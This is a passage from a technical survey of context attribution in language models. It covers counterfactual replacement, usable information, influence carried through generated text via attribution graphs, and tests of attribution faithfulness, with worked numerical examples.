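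MIRAGE's untuned threshold is also relative to each answer's average, so an answer that hardly uses the documents will usually still have a few tokens above the threshold, and an answer that relies on them throughout may have many dependent tokens below it.

### Changing a fact instead of removing it

Removing a document changes the format of the prompt as well as its content. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, keep the format and change only what a rule or a piece of evidence says. They hold the response fixed and measure the change in each token's log-probability, which they call the stepwise score shift:

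$$\delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid C, x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{C}, x, y_{<t}), \qquad \Phi(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t$$

Here $C$ is the original context, $\tilde{C}$ is the altered one, $x$ is the query and $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. The sum $\Phi$, called the response trajectory score shift, is the change in the log-probability of the whole response.

The size of the shift depends on the replacement. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 with a document that names Paris, 0.5 with no document, and 0.05 with a document that names Lyon. Removing the original document lowers the log probability of "Paris" by 0.85 bits, but replacing it with the Lyon document lowers it by 4.2 bits. Much of the larger drop comes from the evidence for Lyon.

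A large shift also doesn't mean the model will write the token. A word whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.08 gains 3 bits but remains unlikely. Chen and colleagues studied such failures in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by increasing what the evidence contributes through attention. Where a model had been about to get a fact wrong, adding twice the usual contribution made it choose the right token in 44% of cases. For real hallucinations from the RAGTruth dataset, four times the contribution corrected 33%, compared with 5% for a random change of the same size. Failures to follow a rule were harder to fix because the correct token was so far behind that even 16 times the contribution never put it first.

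### Information that a model can use

Ordinary mutual information can greatly overstate how much a context helps a model, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, give the example of a prompt that contains a hashed password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The hash almost identifies the password in theory, but it doesn't help a language model predict the password.

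Usable information counts only what a given family of predictors can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the usable information in a context $X$ as a difference between two losses:

$$\text{usable information} = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$$

Here $L_{\text{with}}$ is the lowest average loss (negative log-probability) that any predictor in the family can reach when it sees $X$, and $L_{\text{without}}$ is the lowest it can reach without $X$. To estimate the difference, a researcher can train one model with the extra context and another without it, then compare their losses on new text.

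If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information is the same as mutual information. Otherwise, decrypting a message adds usable information even though it adds no mutual information. Usable information also depends on direction, since it is easy to predict a hash from a password but hard to do the reverse. It can't be negative on average, because a predictor can always ignore $X$, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative for a single example.

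### What matters in distant context

O'Connor and Andreas used this idea to find out which features of distant text help prediction. They trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on Wikipedia articles. Some models saw 512 tokens of earlier text, some saw none, and others saw an altered version. The share of usable information that an alteration removed is

$$\frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

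where each $L$ is a model's average loss on new text. The table shows the results for the first 256 tokens after the altered text and for the 256 tokens after those.

| Change to the earlier text | Information lost, first 256 tokens | Information lost, next 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle the order of three-word groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle words within three-word groups | 14% | 41% |
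| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with older text from the same article | 55% | 69% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Keep only nouns | 20% | None |

Local word order mattered even in distant context, but sentence order mattered much less. Older text from the same article was a poor substitute, so general topic does not explain the benefit. According to the abstract, shuffling words within sentences removes less than 15% of the information at both distances, but in the results section, a full shuffle removes 55% at the longer distance.

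All these percentages are shares of a small total gain. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens reduced perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by about 4%, or 0.06 bits per token.

Keeping only nouns slightly improved the more distant predictions, even though deleting words can't add information. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter text gave the models less to memorize during training.

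The researchers trained a new model for each alteration so that the altered text would be familiar to it. Deleting words did much more harm when they altered the text only at test time. The percentages in the table therefore show how much this type of model can learn to extract from distant text. A developer who wants to explain an existing model's output needs the test-time effect, even though it arises partly because the input is unfamiliar to the model.

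*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured the test-time effect in Llama-3.1-8B, using 449 documents and transcripts in seven languages. It added up to 1,024 tokens of context before a 30-token passage and compared the benefit of the intact context with that of the same words shuffled. The extra benefit of intact order was roughly inversely proportional to the distance. Sentence order helped only within about 100 tokens, and beyond that the benefit came from the sentences' content. This fits the earlier finding about sentence order. However, some of the harm from shuffling words may come from the text being unfamiliar to the model.

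If the benefit per token falls exactly as one over the distance, the tokens 100 to 1,000 places back contribute as much in total as those 10 to 100 places back. Barenholtz emphasizes this result, but it depends on measuring the benefit in perplexity. On a logarithmic scale such as bits, the benefit per token falls as one over the distance to the power of 1.18, so each tenfold range contributes about a third less than the one before it.

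Barenholtz also deleted single sentences. About 90% of nearby sentences helped prediction, compared with 55% to 60% of those more than 500 tokens away. The distant figure is not far above the 50% expected if deletions helped or hurt at random.

Very distant text can still improve predictions on average. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ideal predictor's average uncertainty can't rise as the context grows, provided the statistics of the text don't change with position. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that in many English texts this uncertainty was still falling at context lengths of about 10,000 characters.

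Training also affects how much a model relies on distant text. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of up to 750 million parameters on books, with context windows of 512 to 32,768 tokens. On language modeling tests that supplied no extra context, models trained with windows of around 8,192 tokens did best. They argue that models trained with more useful context store less in their weights, and so would perform worse when that context is missing.

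### Why information in hidden states is hard to measure

A hidden state can't contain more information about the input than the states it was computed from. This is the data processing inequality. If $Z'$ is computed only from $Z$, then for any input $X$,

$$I(X; Z') \le I(X; Z)$$

In a transformer, $Z$ has to include every position that the new state draws on, because attention can bring a single position information about an earlier token from other positions. The positions in a layer taken together can't gain any such information, since they are computed entirely from the layer below.

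Mutual information is much harder to estimate for hidden states than for the next token. A model outputs the probability of every possible next token, but nobody knows the probability of a given hidden state, so researchers have to work from samples. Suppose a state has 4,096 numbers and a researcher divides the range of each into two halves. This gives $2^{4096}$ cells, so almost every sample will have a cell to itself. The cell is then enough to determine the sample's label, so the estimated mutual information with any label is as high as it can be, even if the states are random noise.

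More sophisticated estimators also have limits. Xu and colleagues point out that estimates from one common type can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples compared at once, so measuring 20 bits would take about a million samples. The variance of another type grows at least exponentially with the true value. Researchers therefore usually simplify the hidden states before measuring them, and their results depend on how they do so.

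### Information across layers

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, took hidden states from 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and used the cluster number in place of the state. In a model trained to predict the next token, information about the current token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next one rose. In a model trained to fill in missing words, information about the current token fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues attribute the recovery to information from other positions.

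These results cover prominent information, since the clusters ignore small differences between states. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the exact final state still identifies the whole prompt, including the current token. The falling curve means that the token's identity accounts for less of the large-scale variation between states. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly distinguishes the information a state holds from the information a simple predictor can use, which can be very little if the state encodes it in a complicated form.

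In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) estimated how much information the hidden state at the last position holds about the next token. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and based the estimate on how similar the states in a batch were to one another. The estimate usually peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell in the last few. It rose as the models generated more tokens, but the pattern across layers stayed the same. Chang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold information that generalizes, while the last layers increasingly memorize the training data.

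Their own results show that the estimate can't be the amount of information in the state. For GPT-2 Small on an arithmetic task, the estimate fell from 0.27 at layer 10 to 0.02 at layer 12. Yet on problems like those in training, predictions from layer 12 were right 93% of the time, compared with 53% for layer 10. If the 13 possible answers were equally likely, 93% accuracy would require at least 3 bits of information. The estimate probably reflects how well the similarities between states match the similarities between answers. The drop in accuracy on unfamiliar problems, from 57% to 50% between the same two layers, is better evidence for memorization.

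Chen and colleagues found that changing a rule or a piece of evidence altered the attention updates more in later layers, but the output was more sensitive to changes in earlier layers. The overall effect on the output was therefore largest in the middle to late layers.

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., 2026) estimates how much of a model's hidden states reflects the most recent tokens. It describes each state by its similarity to a set of random directions, then measures how much less the states vary when they share their last token, or their last two or three. During the training of OLMo2 7B, the states first gained information about the upcoming text, then lost some information about the preceding text.

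The estimate began to level off at four tokens of context. This would happen anyway once most contexts occurred only once in the sample, because longer contexts could not divide the states any further, so the leveling off does not by itself show that the states mostly encode very local text. Conklin and colleagues found four-token sequences too rare for reliable estimates and focused on one to three tokens.

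This approach can't measure what remains of a prompt hundreds of tokens back, because almost every context of that length is unique. The problem is much smaller if a researcher compares only a few known prompts. When the researcher picks one of two prompts at random, the choice carries only one bit, and a classifier's accuracy at identifying the prompt gives a lower bound on how much of that bit survives in the model's text. Xiang's classifier identified the prompt's language from text written by Pythia-160m 84% of the time, so the text held at least 0.37 bits about that choice.

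## Influence that passes through the model's own generated text

A prompt can affect the end of a long response through sentences the model wrote earlier in that response. Suppose the prompt is a word problem in which a box holds 12 eggs, Anna buys four boxes and she uses half the eggs. The model writes "That makes 48 eggs" and then "Half of 48 is 24". The 48 in the last sentence comes from the model's own text. If an attribution method measures only the prompt's direct effect on that sentence, it may assign the number of boxes a score near zero, although the answer depends on that number.

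A small example shows how to recover the missing credit. Let the prompt contain two tokens, A and B, and suppose an attribution method gives these shares of influence:

| | Prompt token A | Prompt token B | First generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Second generated token | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Direct attribution of the second generated token gives A nothing and B 0.2. To include indirect influence, combine the shares as attention rollout does, multiplying along each path and adding up the paths:

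$$A: 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72 \qquad B: 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$$

A now has the larger share, all of it through the first generated token.

### Attribution graphs

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turned this calculation into a method called CAGE:

1. For each generated token, a base method such as deletion or integrated gradients scores every earlier token, including the ones the model generated. The scores fill one row of a table.
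2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total, so that the row adds up to one.
3. The table defines a graph whose links all run from earlier tokens to later ones. CAGE adds up the paths of every length.

If $G$ is the table written as a square matrix, $G^2$ contains the two-step paths, $G^3$ the three-step paths, and so on. The total is

$$G + G^2 + G^3 + \dots = G(I - G)^{-1}$$

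The sum has finitely many terms because no path can return to an earlier token. The paper also gives a formula for a single token which, read literally, covers only paths with at most one generated token in between. Suppose a third generated token depends half on the first, where A's share is 0.9, and half on the second, where A's share is 0.72. The full sum gives A a share of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.72 = 0.81$ in the third token, but the shorter formula gives 0.45 because it omits the path through both earlier generated tokens.

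Since every row adds up to one, all the credit for each generated token goes back to the prompt. CAGE therefore can't show that a word came from knowledge stored in the model's weights. Even if a capital city's name comes from training, the prompt tokens' scores for it still add up to one.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five base methods. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to math word problems and attributed the model's final sentence to the prompt. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE covered more of the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. Walker and Ewetz's figures give an average gain of 87% for two of the base methods, sentence masking and ReAgent, and 9% for the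 other three. The measure treats all relevant sentences as equally important, which favors methods that spread credit widely.

CAGE also beat direct attribution in all 120 comparisons on deletion tests. The average improvement ranged from 11% to 16%, depending on the set of tests, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.184 versus 0.185.

Direct reliance on the prompt can fall and then rise again as a response goes on. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a similar table for four reasoning models by removing one prompt sentence or reasoning step at a time and measuring the effect on the probability of every later step. The prompt's importance relative to earlier reasoning was high at first, fell gradually, then rose again to a peak roughly 50% to 80% of the way through. They suggest that the models were returning to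 the question to check their answers, but they have not yet tested this.

### Tracing visual evidence through reasoning

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied path sums to models that answer questions about images. These models divide an image into patches and process them together with the words. In one example, the answer depended on an officer's cap, and information about the cap reached the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 patches. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd.

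Their method, VTRACE, fills its table from one run of the model. It measures how closely the vector that attention brings from an earlier token lines up with the total attention update at a later one. Before comparing them, it subtracts the average vector for image patches or for words, so that each token gets credit only for what distinguishes it from others of its kind. It then divides the whole table by its largest entry to get $W$ and adds up the paths:

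$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much weight longer paths get. Because the entries of $W$ are not shares of a total and a long response has very many paths, the choice of $\gamma$ can determine whether short or long paths dominate.

VTRACE also corrects the balance between images and text, because other methods tend to rank words above the image patches that matter. It masks all the image patches, then all the prompt's words, then both, and uses the Shapley value to split the joint effect between image and text. If the log-probability of the response falls by 4, 6 and 12 in these three runs, the image gets 5 and the text gets 7. VTRACE then rescales the image scores to match this ratio.

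On six visual reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE's deletion score averaged 18.0% lower (better) than the best of seven other methods. Its score on the reverse test, which starts with the tokens masked and restores the highest-ranked ones first, was 7.1% higher. Most of this improvement came from the path sum. Without it, the restoration score fell from 0.610 to 0.470, below the average of about 0.54 for information flow routes in the main tests.

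FlowTracer, one of the seven competitors, also builds a graph from attention but keeps only the flow that leads to the answer. Its paper, *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), cautions that attention doesn't fully explain reasoning and that very long contexts may make the graph noisier. VTRACE's table also depends on attention, so both cautions apply to it.

### Tracing claims through conversations

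In long conversations with AI agents, the intermediate text can be a whole turn. *Tokengeist* gives the example of an airline agent telling a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". That claim depends on an earlier turn in which the agent decided that the customer was eligible. The agent based that decision on the customer's stated health reason and on an insurance record it had looked up with the customer's ID. Direct attribution gives its highest score to a message that confirms the cancellation and contains nothing about insurance.

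Tokengeist traces the claim backward without multiplying scores. It picks the three earlier turns that score highest for the claim, then does the same for each of those turns, for up to eight steps. It stops at messages from the user or the system. When it reaches a tool result, such as the output of a database lookup, it moves to the turn where the agent called the tool. Finally, it removes links that score below 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

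The paper tests this on 3,592 passages from two sets of conversations with AI agents, where each passage has a reference graph of its sources. On the larger set, which involves airline and retail customers, tracing raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two attention-based scoring methods. Following only the fixed links between tool results and tool calls added at most 4 percentage points, so most of the gain came from repeating the attribution.

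Tracing finds more sources partly because it visits more turns. When it used simple text similarity to choose the turns, it still found 76.5% of the original sources, but its F1 score for the links between turns was only 14.7%. With average attention on Llama-3.1-8B, that score was 52.5%, compared with 20.3% for direct attribution. The comparison favors tracing because direct attribution can't produce links between two earlier turns.

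The reference graphs also came from AI models, and humans checked a sample. GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns in the customer service conversations, while smaller models did the attribution. The results therefore show that tracing can reconstruct where information plausibly came from, but not that GPT-4.1 actually drew on those sources. The advantage remained in a smaller test in which models traced text they had written themselves. On 398 passages, Llama's score for the links rose from 32.1% to 58.7%.

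### When multiplying influences misleads

Multiplying effects along a path is exact in a linear system whose table contains only direct effects. If raising A by one unit raises the first generated value by 0.9, and raising that value by one unit raises the second by 0.8, then raising A by one unit raises the second by 0.72 through the first. Generated text doesn't behave this way because each token is either written or not. If the model always picks the most probable token, and deleting A lowers the probability of the first token from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still writes the same token, so the deletion doesn't affect the second token by changing the first.

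The table may also count some influence twice. When a researcher deletes a prompt sentence but keeps the generated text fixed, the hidden states of that text still change, so a score meant to measure direct influence also includes influence relayed through the generated text. Multiplying scores can then count part of that relayed influence again. VTRACE has less of this problem because its entries cover only what attention carries directly from one position to another.

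Another assumption is that a later sentence uses the part of the intermediate sentence that came from the prompt token being scored. Suppose the model writes "Anna has 12 apples and Ben has 7 pears", taking each fact from a different prompt sentence, and then writes "Ben eats one pear, leaving 6". Scoring whole sentences could give half the credit for the last sentence to the prompt sentence about Anna's apples, which had nothing to do with it. Scoring individual tokens reduces this problem, but a single hidden state can also combine several facts.

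Repetition creates a similar ambiguity. If a model restates a prompt sentence before using it, the answer may depend on the original or the copy, or either one may be enough. Adding up the paths may correctly credit the original, but it doesn't show whether the model needed the copy. Walker and Ewetz give an example in which a model copies the second, third and fifth facts from a list. When they explain the last two copies, CAGE also credits the second fact. They interpret this as the model keeping track of which facts it has already used. But the first copy may have influenced the later ones only by setting their format, in which case the content of the second fact didn't matter.

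The tokens along a path of influence may mean nothing to a reader. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found high attribution scores on spaces, delimiters and other filler. One indentation token scored in the top 5% in 29.5% of its occurrences. In one example with Gemma-4-E4B-it, intervening at a filler token changed the distribution of the text that followed, so at least some of these scores reflected a real effect.

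Effects along different paths can also cancel out. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, constructs a chain in which a retrieval step returns 0 or 1. A later step copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two. When the later step reverses the value, the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval step returned, so the retrieval step has a total effect of zero. However, its direct effect, with the later step held fixed, has a size of 0.25.

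Opposing effects also make percentages misleading. If the direct effect is −1 and the effect through later text is 3, the total is 2, and the later text appears to account for 150% of it. CAGE avoids such results by discarding negative scores, but this can overstate the net effect.

Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores make the path sum unstable, with values that grow very large or keep changing sign. In a test on 100 examples with Qwen 3 8B and sentence masking, CAGE had a deletion score of 0.186, compared with 0.214 with raw scores (lower is better). They conclude that relaxing either constraint consistently makes the results worse, but their table shows that leaving out the normalization slightly improved the score, from 0.351 to 0.346, when the base method multiplied attention by integrated gradients.

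*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the negative effects by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen tokens masked. It then traces the change in the response's log-probability backward through the model, dividing the change at each operation among that operation's inputs. For example, if an attention weight rises from 1 to 3 and the value it multiplies rises from 2 to 4, the product rises by 10, from 2 to 12. The method attributes 6 of that increase to the weight and 4 to the value. (Real attention weights can't exceed 1, but the arithmetic is the same.) The final scores can be positive or negative and add up to the measured change.

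On one standard deletion test, DeltaTrace had the best score in 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. Its lead was large on math problems, where it scored 0.232 and the next best method scored 0.349 (lower is better). But like leave-one-out, it can't show how a different prompt would have changed the reasoning the model wrote.

Measuring influence that passes through the model's own text requires having the model generate text again. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resampled reasoning traces to estimate the importance of individual sentences. In two distilled reasoning models, sentences about planning or handling uncertainty mattered more than those containing calculations or recalled facts. Nguyen points out that regenerating a response and rescoring the original one measure different things, so the two tests may disagree.

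Regeneration also adds randomness. In Mahale's chain, an irrelevant step comes before the retrieval step, so changing the irrelevant step and rerunning everything after it also redraws the retrieval result. Both steps then appear to have the same effect. Reusing the original random numbers correctly gives the irrelevant step an effect of zero. But in about one run in ten, the retrieval step also gets zero, because its two effects cancel.

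### Models that write in no fixed order

Diffusion language models have no fixed sequence of earlier and later tokens for an attribution graph to follow. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) study a type that starts with a masked passage and fills it in over many steps. Words on the right can influence words on the left. They therefore compute separate scores for each step and layer.

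DLIG applies integrated gradients to hidden states. At each step, it keeps the partly written text fixed and uses the hidden states with the prompt masked as the baseline. The scores therefore add up to the prompt's effect on how strongly the model favors its chosen words at that step. DLIG shows at which steps the prompt directly supports the chosen words, but it does not multiply influence from one step to the next. A prompt word that affects a later step only through a token the model filled in earlier can therefore get a low score at that step.

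Aswal and Hudelot tested DLIG on DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters. In one task, the model had to choose between two answers by following a chain of facts placed among distractor facts. Support for the correct answer was concentrated on the right chain, especially in the middle and upper layers and at early steps. The concentration was nearly the same in 286 correct answers and 69 wrong ones, so the errors did not seem to come from relying on the distractors. The analysis left out 145 responses that named the wrong subject or gave an answer that was not one of the two options.

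In a second task, the model filled in the missing third sentence of 1,000 five-sentence stories. It used the text on both sides of the gap but relied more on the text before it. Greater reliance on the surrounding text correlated with better sentences only at later steps, after the model had settled on most of the words. Quality was measured by word overlap with the original sentence, which averaged only about 12%, so the results are weak evidence of how a more capable diffusion model uses its context.

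## Testing whether attribution scores are right

Attribution methods often disagree, and there is usually no known correct answer to check them against. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to the same classifier and film review. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, while two others gave it the lowest.

Faithfulness is how well attribution scores match what actually changes the model's output. A researcher can record every number in a model's computation, but none of them measures which words mattered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore judge faithfulness by proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

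Human judgment is a poor test of attribution scores because a model may not use the words a person would. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about documents, then replaced the questions with blanks. The model still chose the same answer in 64% of cases. A person would call the question essential, but a faithful attribution method would have to rate it as less important in many of these cases.

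### Deleting or keeping the top-scored units

The most common test deletes the units with the highest scores and measures the effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this test for ContextCite and defined the top-$k$ drop as

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus T_k)$$

where $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring units. If deleting three sentences lowers the probability of the response from 0.60 to 0.15, the drop is 1.39 nats. The method with the larger drop has found the more important sentences.

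The opposite of the deletion test keeps only the top-scored units and measures how much of the output remains. This checks whether those units are sufficient for the output, while deletion checks whether they are necessary. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses both tests, removing tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, express both as shares of what the context adds to the model's accuracy:

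$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{top only}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{top removed}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $A$ is the model's accuracy when given the full context, no context, only the top units, or everything except the top units. The same formulas work with probabilities. In the earlier example of two sentences that state the same fact, the model's probability was 0.10 with neither sentence, 0.88 with one and 0.90 with both. If a method picks only one of them, the sufficiency is 0.98 but the necessity is 0.03. If the model needs both sentences, picking one gives a sufficiency of 0 and a necessity of 1.

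Trinh and colleagues combine the two measures by taking the square root of their product. In the example, the highest possible score for picking one sentence is 0.16 when either sentence is enough and 0 when the model needs both. Picking both sentences gives a perfect 1 in either case. A low combined score can therefore mean that $k$ is too small, not that the ranking is wrong.

### Predicting the effect of random deletions

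Top-$k$ tests ignore the scores of all the other units. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses every score. The researcher deletes random sets of units and predicts the result of each deletion by adding up the scores of the units that remain:

$$\hat f(v) = \sum_i \tau_i v_i, \qquad \text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\ \{\hat f(v_1), \dots, \hat f(v_m)\}\big)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the score of unit $i$, $v_i$ is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if not, and $f(v)$ is the actual probability of the original response. The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 if the predictions put the deletions in the right order.

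LDS compares only the order, so it can't show whether the scores are the right size. For the two duplicate sentences, leave-one-out scores predict 0 with neither present, 0.02 with one and 0.04 with both. The true probabilities have the same order, so the LDS is a perfect 1, even though the scores greatly understate the effect of deleting both sentences.

### Why removal tests favor removal methods

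A test that deletes text favors methods that also delete text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that no method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because the two measure the same thing. Ju and colleagues argue that this approach to testing is circular. A deletion test applied to one token is leave-one-out, so it measures how closely the tested method agrees with leave-one-out.

They demonstrated this by applying three methods to a BERT model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with words that are likely in that position according to BERT. HEDGE replaces the other words with padding and measures how confident the model's prediction remains. Each column of the table is a different test, and higher scores are better.

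| Method | Delete high-scoring words | Replace high-scoring words | Pad low-scoring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each of the three methods scored highest on the test that most resembled it, although Marg's lead was small. A researcher could therefore make any of them look best by choosing the matching test.

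How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in their work on AT2, and Liaw and colleagues use scores to estimate the effect of removing text. For that purpose, a removal test measures how well a fast method approximates a slow one, which is what a developer without enough compute for the ablations needs to know. The test does not provide independent evidence of how the model used the text.

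Some researchers test attribution scores without deleting tokens, by checking whether similar sentences get similar scores. Ju and colleagues object that a model may process two similar sentences quite differently even when it gives the same answer. In that case, a faithful method should give them different scores.

### Damage from the test itself

Removing text can make the output worse even when the text was irrelevant. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested retrieval of a fact from contexts of 32,000 tokens that were mostly neutral filler. Accuracy was 96% to 99% with the filler visible and 48% to 54% with it masked. Masking kept the remaining tokens in their original positions, which left long gaps between them of a kind absent from the model's training. A test that keeps only the attributed tokens and masks the rest would create the same gaps, and could make a correct attribution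 look insufficient.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful only relative to a stated set of changes to the input. The scores must predict the effects of those changes within a set tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in the same way. Most language models have had no such training, so tests that remove tokens usually fail the second condition.

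Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, propose comparing each explanation with random selections of the same size. Their method keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removes or replaces the rest, and measures how much of the prediction remains:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{top tokens kept}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. ICE then does the same with 50 random sets of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation no better than chance should win about 50% of the time.

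In one example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty input. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a score of 0.72, a retention of 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. If ICE instead replaces the removed words with words from other reviews, the score is 0.61, the retention is 0.39 and the win rate is 68%.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven models and four English datasets. The gap between deletion and replacement was largest for Llama 3.2 3B on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. This gap was exceptional, as the median difference on the three datasets with short texts was only 1.7 percentage points in favor of deletion. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher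 win rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little readable text. Changing the procedure moved five of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that the researchers use for positive evidence.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 English results had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those 18 came from gradients. In some reviews, the gradient ranked the opening "a" highest and ignored the adjectives. But half of the 18 were between 45% and 50%, close enough to chance that many of them may be noise.

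Results in six other languages varied more widely. With deletion, attention had a win rate of 82.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B in German but 29.7% for GPT-2 in Turkish and 15.8% for GPT-2 in French. The French figure is doubtful because it rose to 37.6% when the researchers used English reviews translated into French, and a separate table in the paper gives 49.0% for the same model, language, method and share of tokens. Rewording the prompt also raised GPT-2's win rate on short English reviews from 43% to 73%. Basu and Chakraborty do not rank the languages, and these results would not support a ranking.

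The random baseline is useful even where the individual figures are uncertain. Basu and Chakraborty also examined which steps in a model's written reasoning mattered, using 120 combinations of model, task and measure. They compared ICE, which tests the chosen steps against random ones, with ERASER, an older benchmark that reports raw scores. The verdicts differed in 53 cases, and in 49 of those the result was positive under ERASER but not under ICE. These counts depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose. In one case, removing the chosen steps had an effect of 0.95 on ERASER's scale but beat only 19% of random choices, because removing almost any steps would have damaged the answer.

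### Soft tests and the number of words kept

A test that deletes the top 20% of tokens treats scores of 0.9 and 0.6 alike if both fall in that 20%. Soft tests instead use the size of the scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines two soft tests, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for necessity, both of which require scores between 0 and 1.

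Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score $s_i$ and replaces the embeddings of the other tokens with zeros. Soft-NC instead removes each token with probability $s_i$. Both compare the resulting next-token distribution $P'$ with the original $P$ using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common:

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_w \left(\sqrt{p_w} - \sqrt{p'_w}\right)^2}$$

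Let $H_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero. The two measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Results on these measures aren't comparable between dense methods, which give many tokens high scores, and sparse methods, which give high scores to only a few. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.64, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16. The second set is the first set squared, so both methods rank the words identically. But Soft-NS keeps an average of 2.4 words for the first method and 1.5 for the second. The first method will probably get a better result simply because the model sees more of the text.

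Huang and Chan found this problem in practice. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while four gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21. The random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.086 to 0.089 for the gradient methods.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and input so that the average matches a target $\pi$:

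$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

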